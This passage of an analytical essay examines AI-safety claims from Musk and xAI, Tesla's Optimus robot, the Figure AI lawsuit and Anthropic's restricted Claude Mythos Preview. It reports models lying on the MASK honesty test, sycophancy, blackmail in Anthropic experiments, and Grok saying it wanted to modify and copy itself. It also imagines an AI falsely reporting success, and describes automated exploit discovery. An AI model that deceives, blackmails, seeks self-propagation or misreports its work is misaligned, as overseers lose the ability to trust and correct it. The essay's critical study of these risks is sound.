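Musk explained his reasoning more fully in July 2023, in remarks that Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic. He argued that programming morality into an AI would raise the question of whose morality to use. It might also backfire, because a model that learns good behavior also learns its opposite and might switch to it. He preferred to make the AI "maximally curious." He said such an AI would favor humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars."

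Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. An AI that found people interesting might let half of them flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand, work out the general principles and then rely on simulations. Even an AI that wanted to study happy people would eventually finish. Alexander notes that researchers have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments.

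The comparison with Mars doesn't answer this objection, because it only ranks two planets by how interesting they are. A geologist who finds a cliff more interesting than a parking lot may still hammer pieces off the cliff. Keeping people alive and free would also take land and energy that an AI could use for research. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, concludes that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal for that reason.

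Truthfulness doesn't guarantee good aims either. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post, distinguishes wanting the truth as a means to something else from wanting it for its own sake, as a child who loves dinosaurs does. An AI with the first motive could have any goal, since even a poisoner needs accurate beliefs about arsenic. If it wants truth for its own sake, it may treat people as scientists treat fruit flies.

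No one knows how to train an AI to be curious in exactly the intended way, either. Alexander imagines an AI that is rewarded whenever it acts curious. It uncovers lost Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, which pleases its developers. But several goals would produce the same behavior. One is to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and a powerful enough AI might achieve that by emptying it of atoms.

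Alexander acknowledges that every AI company has this problem, but he thinks Musk's plan makes it harder to solve. If Musk built an AI that followed orders, he could tell it to try being curious, then to stop if it began dissecting people. If he made it curious first, he might not be able to stop it. He would also still be choosing one goal for everybody, so he would still face the question of whose morality to use. And if training can flip good behavior into its opposite, it could presumably flip curiosity too.

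xAI doesn't seem to rely on the theory in practice. In its safety framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it trains models to be honest, to decline harmful requests and to obey a hierarchy of instructions, and that it adds filters for the most dangerous topics. These are conventional methods, and obedience to instructions is close to what Alexander recommended.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that testers asked the model what it would choose to do without any duties or constraints. The model expressed desires to modify itself, increase its own intelligence, propagate itself and explore the universe. These answers may come from science fiction in the training data, so they are weak evidence of what the model would actually do. But they include two classic warning signs of an AI escaping human control as well as the curiosity Musk hoped for, and xAI does not report that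 the model expressed any wish to look after people.

### The danger of an AI that has to lie

Musk's better argument is about deception. He warned that forcing a model to contradict known facts can create conflicts in how it makes decisions, according to Aigazine's *Elon Musk Warns AI Safety Requires Truth-Seeking Systems*. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to hide a mission's purpose from the astronauts it later kills.

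The concern has a sound basis, though a film is not evidence for it. People supervise an AI partly by asking what it did and why. Suppose an AI that was rewarded in training for reassuring answers deletes a customer database by mistake. It reports that all is well, and the engineers discover the loss only when customers complain. A more capable AI could hide something worse. If it answered honestly, people would have a chance to intervene even if its goals were bad.

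Some research supports this concern. *A Benchmark for Measuring Honesty in AI Systems* introduces MASK, a test of whether models will contradict their own beliefs under pressure, and reports results for 30 widely used models. xAI cites MASK to argue that larger models may become more accurate without becoming more honest.

Honesty may also not be enough to make an AI safe, because a model that never lied could still blackmail someone with a true secret. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes experiments by Anthropic in which leading models from several companies often resorted to blackmail when researchers left them few other ways to protect their interests.

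Musk's case is weakest where it extends the argument about deception to political caution. *If Anyone Builds It* grants that AI companies try hard to avoid giving offense, and that this can make answers evasive or biased. But a chatbot that declines to give an opinion on abortion is not hiding its actions from its supervisors. The argument about deception gives every company a reason to make its models honest, and it favors Grok only if Grok is more honest than its rivals.

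### Grok's failures in public

Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported that on July 8, 2025, Grok attacked Jews in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler." It also praised Adolf Hitler. xAI had instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated, but what it posted was hateful and false. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the episode as an example of a basic problem, that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. One failure can't establish so general a claim, and the instruction may not have been the only cause.

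Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated," a serious fault in a product meant to seek the truth. xAI deleted most of the more offensive posts, apologized, and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. Such a block filters the model's output without changing what the model tends to write.

xAI launched Grok 4 the next day. Users soon noticed that the new model searched for Musk's views before answering questions about politics, including the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and so looked up what Musk or the company had said in order to align itself with them. When people asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme. Nolan reports that xAI adjusted the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's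 message, and published the changes. The company eventually had to order Grok not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial subjects.

There is no sign that xAI intended this habit. That makes it stronger evidence about Musk's plan, because it shows how far a model's behavior can drift from its developer's stated goal. Musk had rejected moral training partly because somebody would have to choose the morals, but Grok then relied on his views for moral guidance. He blamed faults in the underlying model and proposed training later versions on cleaner data.

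xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the company had committed itself to publishing information of this kind. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless." Marks works for a competitor, but the gap was easy for anyone to confirm. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20, six weeks after the launch.

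That winter, users had Grok edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Some of the pictures showed children. In January 2026, the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. X limited image generation on its platform to paying subscribers, then said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. On January 22, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable," citing poor age verification and failing content moderation.

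A more truthful chatbot would not have prevented this, since the people who asked for the pictures knew they were fake. The harm came from weak limits on what users could do. xAI's later documents contain little evidence of whether the fixes worked. The company says in the Grok 4.20 card that the model can generate images through a separate tool, Grok Imagine, but reports no tests of those images.

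### What xAI's honesty tests found

On August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) published its first full safety framework, which set out the conditions for releasing a model. The only numerical condition for the risk of people losing control of an AI was a dishonesty rate below 50% on the MASK benchmark.

In the test, the examiner puts the model in a situation that pushes it to lie, then asks for its belief in a neutral setting and compares the two answers. For example, an operator might instruct the model to write a press statement denying a product recall. When asked neutrally, the model says the recall took place. The statement counts as a lie if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently. Because the questions are designed to elicit lies, a score of 43 percent does not mean that the model lies in 43 percent of ordinary conversations.

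| Model | xAI's report | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 46–49% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | August 2026 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

A limit of 1 in 2 is lenient, since a model that lied 40 percent of the time when asked to would pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit is even looser than it looks, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, an earlier model, lied in 63 percent of cases, was honest in 14 percent, and evaded the question or gave some other response in 23 percent. xAI calculates honesty by subtracting the rate of lying from 100 percent, which would give Grok 2 a score of 37 percent.

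AI Lab Watch also objects that MASK measures whether a model lies when told to, which is only loosely related to whether it would pursue its own goals. A model could also behave well because it recognized the test. This is a persuasive criticism of xAI's plan for keeping control of its models. But MASK comes close to testing the danger in Musk's HAL story, where the computer has orders to deceive. The model Musk was presenting as the world's smartest AI lied in more than two out of five cases on MASK.

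Six days after setting the limit, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a model that exceeded it. The company argued that the rate of 71.9 percent did not pose serious concerns because the model was for programming and few people would use it as a general assistant. But programmers also need to know whether an AI has really run the tests it says it has run. Requests to write a lie often have no clear criminal purpose, and xAI suggested that its safety training, which taught the model to answer every request without such a purpose, might be partly responsible for the rate.

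xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that honesty training reduced the model's lying, but that both versions of Grok 4.1 still lied more often than Grok 4. Both can be true if Grok 4.1 would have lied even more without the training. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, also rose. Grok 4 went along with users' false answers 7 percent of the time, compared with 19 to 23 percent for Grok 4.1.

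Grok 4.20's rate on the sycophancy test fell to 4 percent, and it supported users' delusions in 2 percent of the relevant scenarios, down from 8 percent for Grok 4.1. On another test, xAI gave the model the same question from users with opposing beliefs, such as one who thinks aliens are real and one who doesn't. Its answers differed substantially in 35 percent of these pairs, which means at least one user in each of those pairs wasn't getting the plain truth. Grok 4's rate was almost the same, at 36 percent.

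xAI thinks that Grok 4.20 may lie less because it follows instructions better. The same improvement had a cost. When a system prompt encouraged misuse, the model cooperated in 32 percent of scenarios, twice the rate of Grok 4. An operator who wants honesty is more likely to get it from such a model, and so is an operator who wants help with a crime.

The fall from 27 percent to about 1 percent is harder to interpret. *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) explains that xAI no longer counts a response as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The change is reasonable, because an actor who says he is the king of Denmark isn't lying. But without scores for the older models under the new rule, nobody can tell how much of the fall comes from better models and how much from more lenient grading.

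The same card allows a rough comparison with competitors on xAI's own test of how often a model makes unsupported claims:

- Grok 4.5: 0.98 percent
- OpenAI's GPT-5.5: 1.1 percent
- Grok 4.6: 1.7 percent
- Anthropic's Opus 4.8: 3.4 percent

Grok 4.5 narrowly had the lowest rate, which gives some support to Musk's July claim about it. The next Grok model fell behind GPT-5.5. These figures suggest that Grok is competitive on factual accuracy, but they are far from showing that xAI has found a safer kind of AI.

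xAI kept the limit of 1 in 2 in its December 2025 framework but dropped it from the measures against loss of control in the framework that took effect on June 30, 2026. Those measures now refer only to "a set of benchmarks," without naming them or giving a passing score (xAI, 2026). The company's newer models would easily meet the old limit, at least under the new grading, so it had little to lose by keeping that limit or setting a stricter one. xAI also has a failing grade in the AI Safety Index, an outside comparison of AI companies.

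### One more company in the race

Even a truthful Grok could leave the world less safe if building it sped up a dangerous race. In 2023 Musk said he had been reluctant to work on AI because he feared the power of digital superintelligence. At the launch of Grok 4 two years later, he said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

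xAI now reports how well its models help to build their successors. In one trial, an early version of Grok 4.6 spent five hours trying to make its own chat service run faster. It worked through 297 possible improvements and proposed seven changes to the code, three of which xAI adopted. The gains were small, between 1.5 and 3.1 percent, but the company expects models that contribute to their own training to speed up progress in other areas. The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted to slow that progress down.

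Musk can answer that rivals would build powerful AI anyway, and that it is better to have one developer who cares about truth. This argument is somewhat persuasive if Grok is safer than what people would otherwise use, or if xAI's example makes competitors more careful. Neither is evident from xAI's record so far. The company adopted system cards after its rivals did, and its tests do not show a clear lead in honesty.

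### Musk v. Altman

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission by turning it into a business. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and Musk, the first witness, had to defend his account of himself under oath.

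Musk testified that AI was safe only with people who did not want to profit from it, and that otherwise it could end up "killing us all," according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. By that standard, Grok is unsafe too. If a for-profit company can build safe AI after all, OpenAI's change of structure does not prove that its models are dangerous. Musk could say that he would prefer a world of nonprofit laboratories and competes for profit only because others do, but OpenAI gave much the same defense when Altman told the court that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI.

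William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked Musk what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures. Musk replied that the company couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. When Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card," an informal name for a system card, Musk said, "Why would it be a card?" Musk's company xAI had been publishing such documents since the previous August.

Savitt suggested that Musk's alarm about AI grew whenever somebody else was in control, though he did not dispute that advanced AI could be dangerous. Altman supported this by testifying that Musk insisted on complete control of a possible for-profit subsidiary during the founders' negotiations in 2017. In Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalls that the other founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, and that Musk said he might pass it to his children.

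Musk's motives are unclear from this history. He has warned about AI in public since 2014, nine years before he founded xAI, so he can't have invented the danger to sell Grok. If he sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone, he may also want to control it because he trusts himself more than other people. His lawsuit against OpenAI is ambiguous too. He asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, which suggests he wasn't simply after money. But he also asked the court to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's conversion into a business, which would have badly hurt xAI's competitor.

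Altman was not a neutral witness. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Musk's lawyers questioned Altman's honesty and pointed to OpenAI's dealings with companies he had a financial stake in. Former board members testified that they had fired him in 2023 over a pattern of behavior related to his candor and resistance to oversight.

On May 18 a nine-person jury found, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to the Associated Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Because the claims were dismissed as too late, the court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise, or whether Musk had sued out of concern for safety or to weaken a rival.

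## Humanoid robots sold as safe: Tesla's Optimus

Tesla, Musk's electric-car company, is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. Musk has used the danger of such robots in two ways. In 2021 and 2022 he promised a robot too slow and weak to threaten anyone, with a stop command that nobody could disable remotely. By 2025 he was telling shareholders that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had more votes in the company.

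### A robot people can outrun

When Musk announced the robot in August 2021, he said Tesla was designing it so that "you can run away from it and most likely overpower it," according to The Drive. He said he hoped nobody would need to, and that anyone who could run faster than five miles an hour would be fine. Fortune (2021) reported that the robot would stand 5 feet 8 inches tall, carry 45 pounds and lift 150.

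A low top speed gives people time to get out of the way and makes a collision less violent. But five miles an hour is jogging speed, fast enough to cross a 12-foot kitchen in less than two seconds. Most healthy adults can run faster than that, but toddlers and many old people can't. A robot that lifts 150 pounds is also stronger than many of the people who might have one at home.

In an April 2022 TED interview, transcribed as *Elon Musk: A future worth getting excited about*, Musk agreed that Optimus might one day play catch with children and bring tea to a grandmother. The interviewer suggested that no lives would be at stake if the robot moved at walking speed. Musk agreed, as long as an AI didn't take over the robot and "murder us in our sleep."

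Musk's remedy was a "localized ROM chip," a chip inside the robot with read-only memory. The robot would stop whenever anyone told it to, and nobody could change that behavior with a remote update. Teslarati's *Elon Musk on Optimus humanoid robot production and price* gives the remark in almost the same words. Musk said such a chip was going to be important, but he did not say that Tesla had built one. Quartz, however, reported that he was implementing it. Quartz also reported that he repeated the promise that people could run from the robot and overpower it, but that line is missing from the transcript's discussion of Optimus and closely matches what he said in 2021.

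At a Tesla presentation that September, Musk said the company had to be careful not to "go down the Terminator path." Dawn's *No Terminator* reports that he also described a tamper-proof stop button. The prototype on stage had limited mobility. Musk joked that it could do more than the audience had seen, but that Tesla hadn't wanted it to fall on its face. Fortune (2022) reported that AI experts were unimpressed.

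A fixed local stop is a sensible idea. Tesla would presumably send the same software to every robot, so an intruder who got into the update system could alter all of them at once, but couldn't change a stop stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. Tesla couldn't remotely repair a fault in the chip either. The chip would also need the power to override the robot's main computer, and somebody would have to be awake to give the order, so it wouldn't help the sleeping family in Musk's joke.

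### The robot in 2026

By August 2026, Tesla was building several hundred Optimus robots a week in Fremont, California, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. Tesla uses most of them for testing, training and collecting data. Those that work in its factories do specific, programmed tasks in tightly controlled, supervised areas. None of these robots is the version Tesla plans to sell, which has to meet stricter standards of durability and reliability.

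Musk now expects to deliver robots to outside customers around the end of 2027. He said in October that the robot's AI, hands and durability still needed work, and that Tesla had to make sure a robot didn't wear out after a month (Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026). In its quarterly update, Tesla called the Fremont operation an "Early Ramp" and gave no production target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). In December Musk still expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026).

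The speed and strength figures from 2021 were targets for a machine that did not yet exist, and it is unclear whether the robot Tesla sells will keep to them. Tesla plans to start with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock, and factory owners will probably want a faster and stronger robot. Supervised areas are a good precaution in the meantime, but they protect people mainly by controlling the robot's surroundings, so a robot that has worked safely there may still be dangerous in a kitchen.

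### How to tell whether a humanoid is safe

Engineers can measure much of what Musk described in general terms. In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a specification that limits how hard robots working beside people may press on different parts of the body. The limit is 140 newtons for a hand, about the force of a 31-pound weight, and 65 newtons for the face. A tester can press or swing the robot's arm against a sensor and compare the reading with the limit. But these limits assume blunt contact. Musk also agreed that Optimus might make dinner, and a robot holding a kitchen knife can injure someone with very little force.

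The other common approach is to make the robot slow down or stop before it touches anyone. Suppose a robot moving at five miles an hour (2.2 meters a second) and a woman walking at 1.6 meters a second are heading toward each other. The robot needs a tenth of a second to react and half a second to brake. In that time she covers about 0.96 meters and the robot about 0.78, so it has to detect her from more than 1.7 meters away. If she steps out from behind a refrigerator one meter away, it will hit her. Whether the robot is slow enough to be safe therefore depends on its sensors and brakes as well as its top speed.

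Stopping is harder for a robot on two legs. An ordinary emergency stop cuts a machine's power, either at once or after bringing it to a halt. Brakes can usually hold a robot arm in place if it is bolted to the floor. A humanoid needs its motors to stay balanced, so it falls over when they lose power. Tesla's 2021 design weighed 125 pounds. If its center of mass dropped by 2.6 feet, the fall would release about as much energy as a 15-pound bowling ball dropped from 22 feet. A child underneath could be badly hurt, even though not all of that energy would go into the child.

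It would be safer for the robot to crouch or sit down before the power is cut, but that requires working motors, sensors and balancing software. This complicates Musk's idea of a fixed chip. If the chip only cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person who shouted. If it signals the main computer to sit the robot down, it relies on a computer that may have malfunctioned or come under an intruder's control. The chip could run its own balancing software, but Tesla would have to get that software right before sealing the chip.

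ISO has been developing a standard for this problem, ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. It was still a working draft in 2025. Until such a standard is in force, a manufacturer that calls its humanoid safe largely chooses its own test. The finished standard would apply to industrial sites, where employers can train workers and mark off areas, so it would leave out much of what a home robot needs.

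### The Figure AI lawsuit

A lawsuit against another robot maker, Figure AI, concerns the same bodily hazards. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in federal court in California on November 21, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had dismissed several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly.

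Gruendel says he warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that Figure "gutted" a safety plan (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could fracture*). Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* adds allegations that impacts in testing were more than twenty times the pain threshold and that the robot had no reliable way to sense people nearby. Two months before the lawsuit, a funding round valued Figure at $39 billion, about 15 times its value in early 2024.

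Figure responded that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were false. No ruling on the allegations appears to have been reported since. Gruendel is seeking damages and Figure has a valuation to protect, so both have a financial interest in being believed. An independent laboratory could test his main technical claims by having the same model of robot strike an instrumented dummy, then checking whether it notices a person who walks up behind it.

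That makes the allegations easier to settle than anything Musk said about the Terminator. A robot that swings its arm too hard needs no hostile intent, and a manufacturer can find the fault in a laboratory before a customer does. The catastrophe in Musk's pitch would require an AI that wanted to harm people or didn't care about them, and that controlled many robots at once. The safeguards he proposed would do different amounts of good in the two cases:

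| Safeguard | Against an accident | Against a hostile AI controlling many robots |
|---|---|---|
| Low top speed | Gives people time to move and softens collisions | Helps people run away, but a slow robot can still lock a door or start a fire |
| Limited strength | Prevents many crushing injuries | Helps less when robots use tools or work together |
| Spoken stop on a fixed chip | Helps anyone who sees the danger in time | Helps if the chip can overrule the AI and someone is there to speak |

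An AI capable of taking over a fleet of robots could probably also do harm through computer networks, and being able to outrun a robot would not protect anyone from that. Optimus's weakness would at best keep the robot from adding much to the danger.

### Who commands the "robot army"

Musk's second remedy concerned control of the fleet. In January 2024 he posted on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25 percent of the votes. Otherwise, he said, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla.

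Musk returned to the subject on an earnings call in October 2025, two weeks before shareholders voted on his new pay plan. The Autopian's *Tesla’s Quarterly Earnings Call Ends With Discussion About What’s Most Important* reproduces Wired's account of the call. If he built an enormous robot army, Musk asked, "can I just be ousted at some point in the future?" He wanted strong influence over it but not control, and in Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025), he asks for enough votes to have that influence, "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane."

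The plan offered him up to $1 trillion in Tesla stock over ten years and would raise his stake from 13 percent to about a quarter. To receive all of it, he would have to meet a series of targets, including:

- a company valuation of $8.5 trillion
- 20 million vehicles delivered
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation
- 1 million Optimus robots delivered

Musk's description of a 25 percent stake as strong influence short of control is fair, though it would make him considerably harder to remove than a 13 percent stake would. Suppose shareholders wanted to replace the directors who supported him, and a simple majority of the votes cast would decide. If everybody voted, his opponents would need about 57 percent of the other shareholders' votes if he held 13 percent, and about 67 percent if he held 25 percent. If a third of the other shares went unvoted, as often happens with small investors,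 they would need about 61 and 75 percent of the votes the other shareholders cast.

Musk said he wanted the votes, not the money, according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Terrorists’ May Stand in the Way of Elon Musk’s Trillionaire Status*. A company can separate the two by issuing shares with extra votes. Musk said in 2024 that he would accept this, but had been told that Tesla, then incorporated in Delaware, could not do it after going public.

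The two largest shareholder advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, recommended voting against the plan because of its size and how much it would dilute other investors' holdings. Norway's sovereign wealth fund voted against it for similar reasons, and because the plan did too little about the risk of depending on one person. On November 6, 2025, shareholders approved the plan with more than 75 percent of the vote. Musk was allowed to vote his own shares.

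A larger stake would protect against some real dangers. Impatient investors might replace a cautious chief executive with one who sold robots to a brutal government or shipped them before the stop command worked. An owner with a quarter of the votes could resist that pressure. But the stake would not protect against a software fault, a break-in or an AI with its own aims, and it would make Musk harder to remove if he were the impatient one. The plan rewards him for delivering a million robots, and none of the targets listed above requires them to be safe. Musk later testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI was safe only with people who did not want to profit from it, which is inconsistent with a trillion-dollar pay plan.

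Musk was proposing to create the danger he described to shareholders. Tesla did not have a robot army in 2025, and a shareholder who feared one could have asked the company not to build it. Musk left that option out because he assumed that someone would command the robots and discussed only who it should be. When he presented the prototype in 2022, he had reassured the audience by pointing to Tesla's shareholders: "If I go crazy, you can fire me."

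An outside body that could halt production or order a recall would offer some protection against a reckless owner as well as a faulty robot. Musk told his TED interviewer that he favored a regulatory agency for AI. On the 2025 call, he made his own voting power the condition for building the robots.

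## A model called too dangerous to release: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic warned about a model that already existed, whereas Musk had asked Tesla's shareholders for protection against robots that Tesla had not yet built. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it was so good at attacking software, and gave selected organizations early access so that they could fix their own software first. Outsiders can check this claim of danger better than any of Musk's, because a government institute tested the model, its successor and several competitors.

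### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known earlier case of a withheld model is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs in passable English. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam, so it published only a small version, less than a tenth the size of the full model. Larger versions followed in May and August. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates had trained their own copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

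Many researchers had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and they seemed to be right when little harm followed. But GPT-2 also wrote too poorly to be much use to propagandists. Later models wrote far better, and machine-written spam and fake articles did become common, so OpenAI was roughly right about the kind of harm but expected it too early. Holding GPT-2 back gained a few months at most.

OpenAI had no remedy to sell in 2019. It did not sell access to GPT-2, and its first commercial language model came a year later. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, later co-founded Anthropic. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, it published a price for those allowed to use it.

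### What Anthropic said the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including at least one in every major operating system and browser. The company said AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding vulnerabilities. It expected the ability to spread soon to people who would not use it safely, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe."

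*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for software vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report. Many copies worked at once on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

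A thousand such runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model for a serious exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. Their success may matter more for public safety than the age of the OpenBSD flaw, because the need for expert skill has long limited who can carry out such attacks.

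Older models could already find flaws but were much worse at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) called the ability to develop exploits one of the primary reasons for the restricted release. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model for this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so any competitor that improved its coding models would probably get it too.

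### Who got access, and on what terms

Project Glasswing had eleven launch partners besides Anthropic. Seven were large technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the chipmakers Broadcom and NVIDIA. The others were two security firms, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic gave no one else access to the model, and it withheld the details of nearly all the flaws because more than 99 percent were still unfixed. It did publish a 244-page system card, its first for a model without a commercial release, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes.

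Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits to use the model. Once the credits were used up, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to organizations that support open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse.

The $100 million in credits would pay for about 5,000 searches that cost as much as the OpenBSD one, or roughly a hundred for each participant. The credits are a large subsidy for defense and also a free trial. Each one costs Anthropic only the computing it uses, which is presumably less than the list price, and a customer that rebuilds its security reviews around the model during the trial is likely to pay for it afterwards. The cash, which maintainers could spend on anything, was 4% of the value of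 the credits.

Amazon put the model on its cloud service the same day. *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (AWS, 2026) advertised leading abilities in "cybersecurity, software coding, and complex reasoning tasks," so the launch of an emergency program also promoted a general-purpose product.

According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the US National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to the model that spring, but CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks and critical infrastructure, did not.

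### "Fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on the Core Memory podcast, as Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports. He compared the company to someone who announces a bomb and then sells bomb shelters.

Altman's shelter comparison is partly fair. Anthropic had made the thing it warned about, and its announcement had the form of an effective fear appeal. But unlike a shelter, which protects only the people inside, a repair to the Linux operating system protects everyone who installs the update, even if they have never heard of Anthropic. Altman also runs Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, which was offering governments its own restricted cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, that same spring.

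OpenAI's warnings soon resembled Anthropic's. In August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. SecurityWeek reported that Astra had found two zero-days by itself in OpenAI's tests, and that OpenAI said the model needed more safeguards before release. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, OpenAI rated it Critical and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This doesn't disprove what Altman said about Anthropic's motives, but he was criticizing a practice his own company also found useful.

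Other critics pointed out that Anthropic had published no overall false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real. If a tool produces 10,000 reports and 3,000 are correct, it has found thousands of real flaws, but it has also given volunteer maintainers 7,000 useless reports to read.

Carlini and colleagues partly answer this. Most of the flaws they describe are errors in how a program handles memory, and an automatic tool can confirm that these errors occur. They had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and Firefox's developers had confirmed all 112 flaws reported by an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Other kinds of flaw often have no such check.

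The researchers also hired security professionals to review reports by hand. The professionals agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reviewed reports and came within one level in 98 percent. These are good results, but they measure only agreement about severity. A copy of the model had also filtered out weak reports before the review, and the researchers sent the flaws that looked most severe to the reviewers first, so it isn't safe to apply the percentages to the thousands of reports that no person had yet examined.

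Some independent experts accepted the case for caution. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison published a post titled *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

### What the UK's tests found

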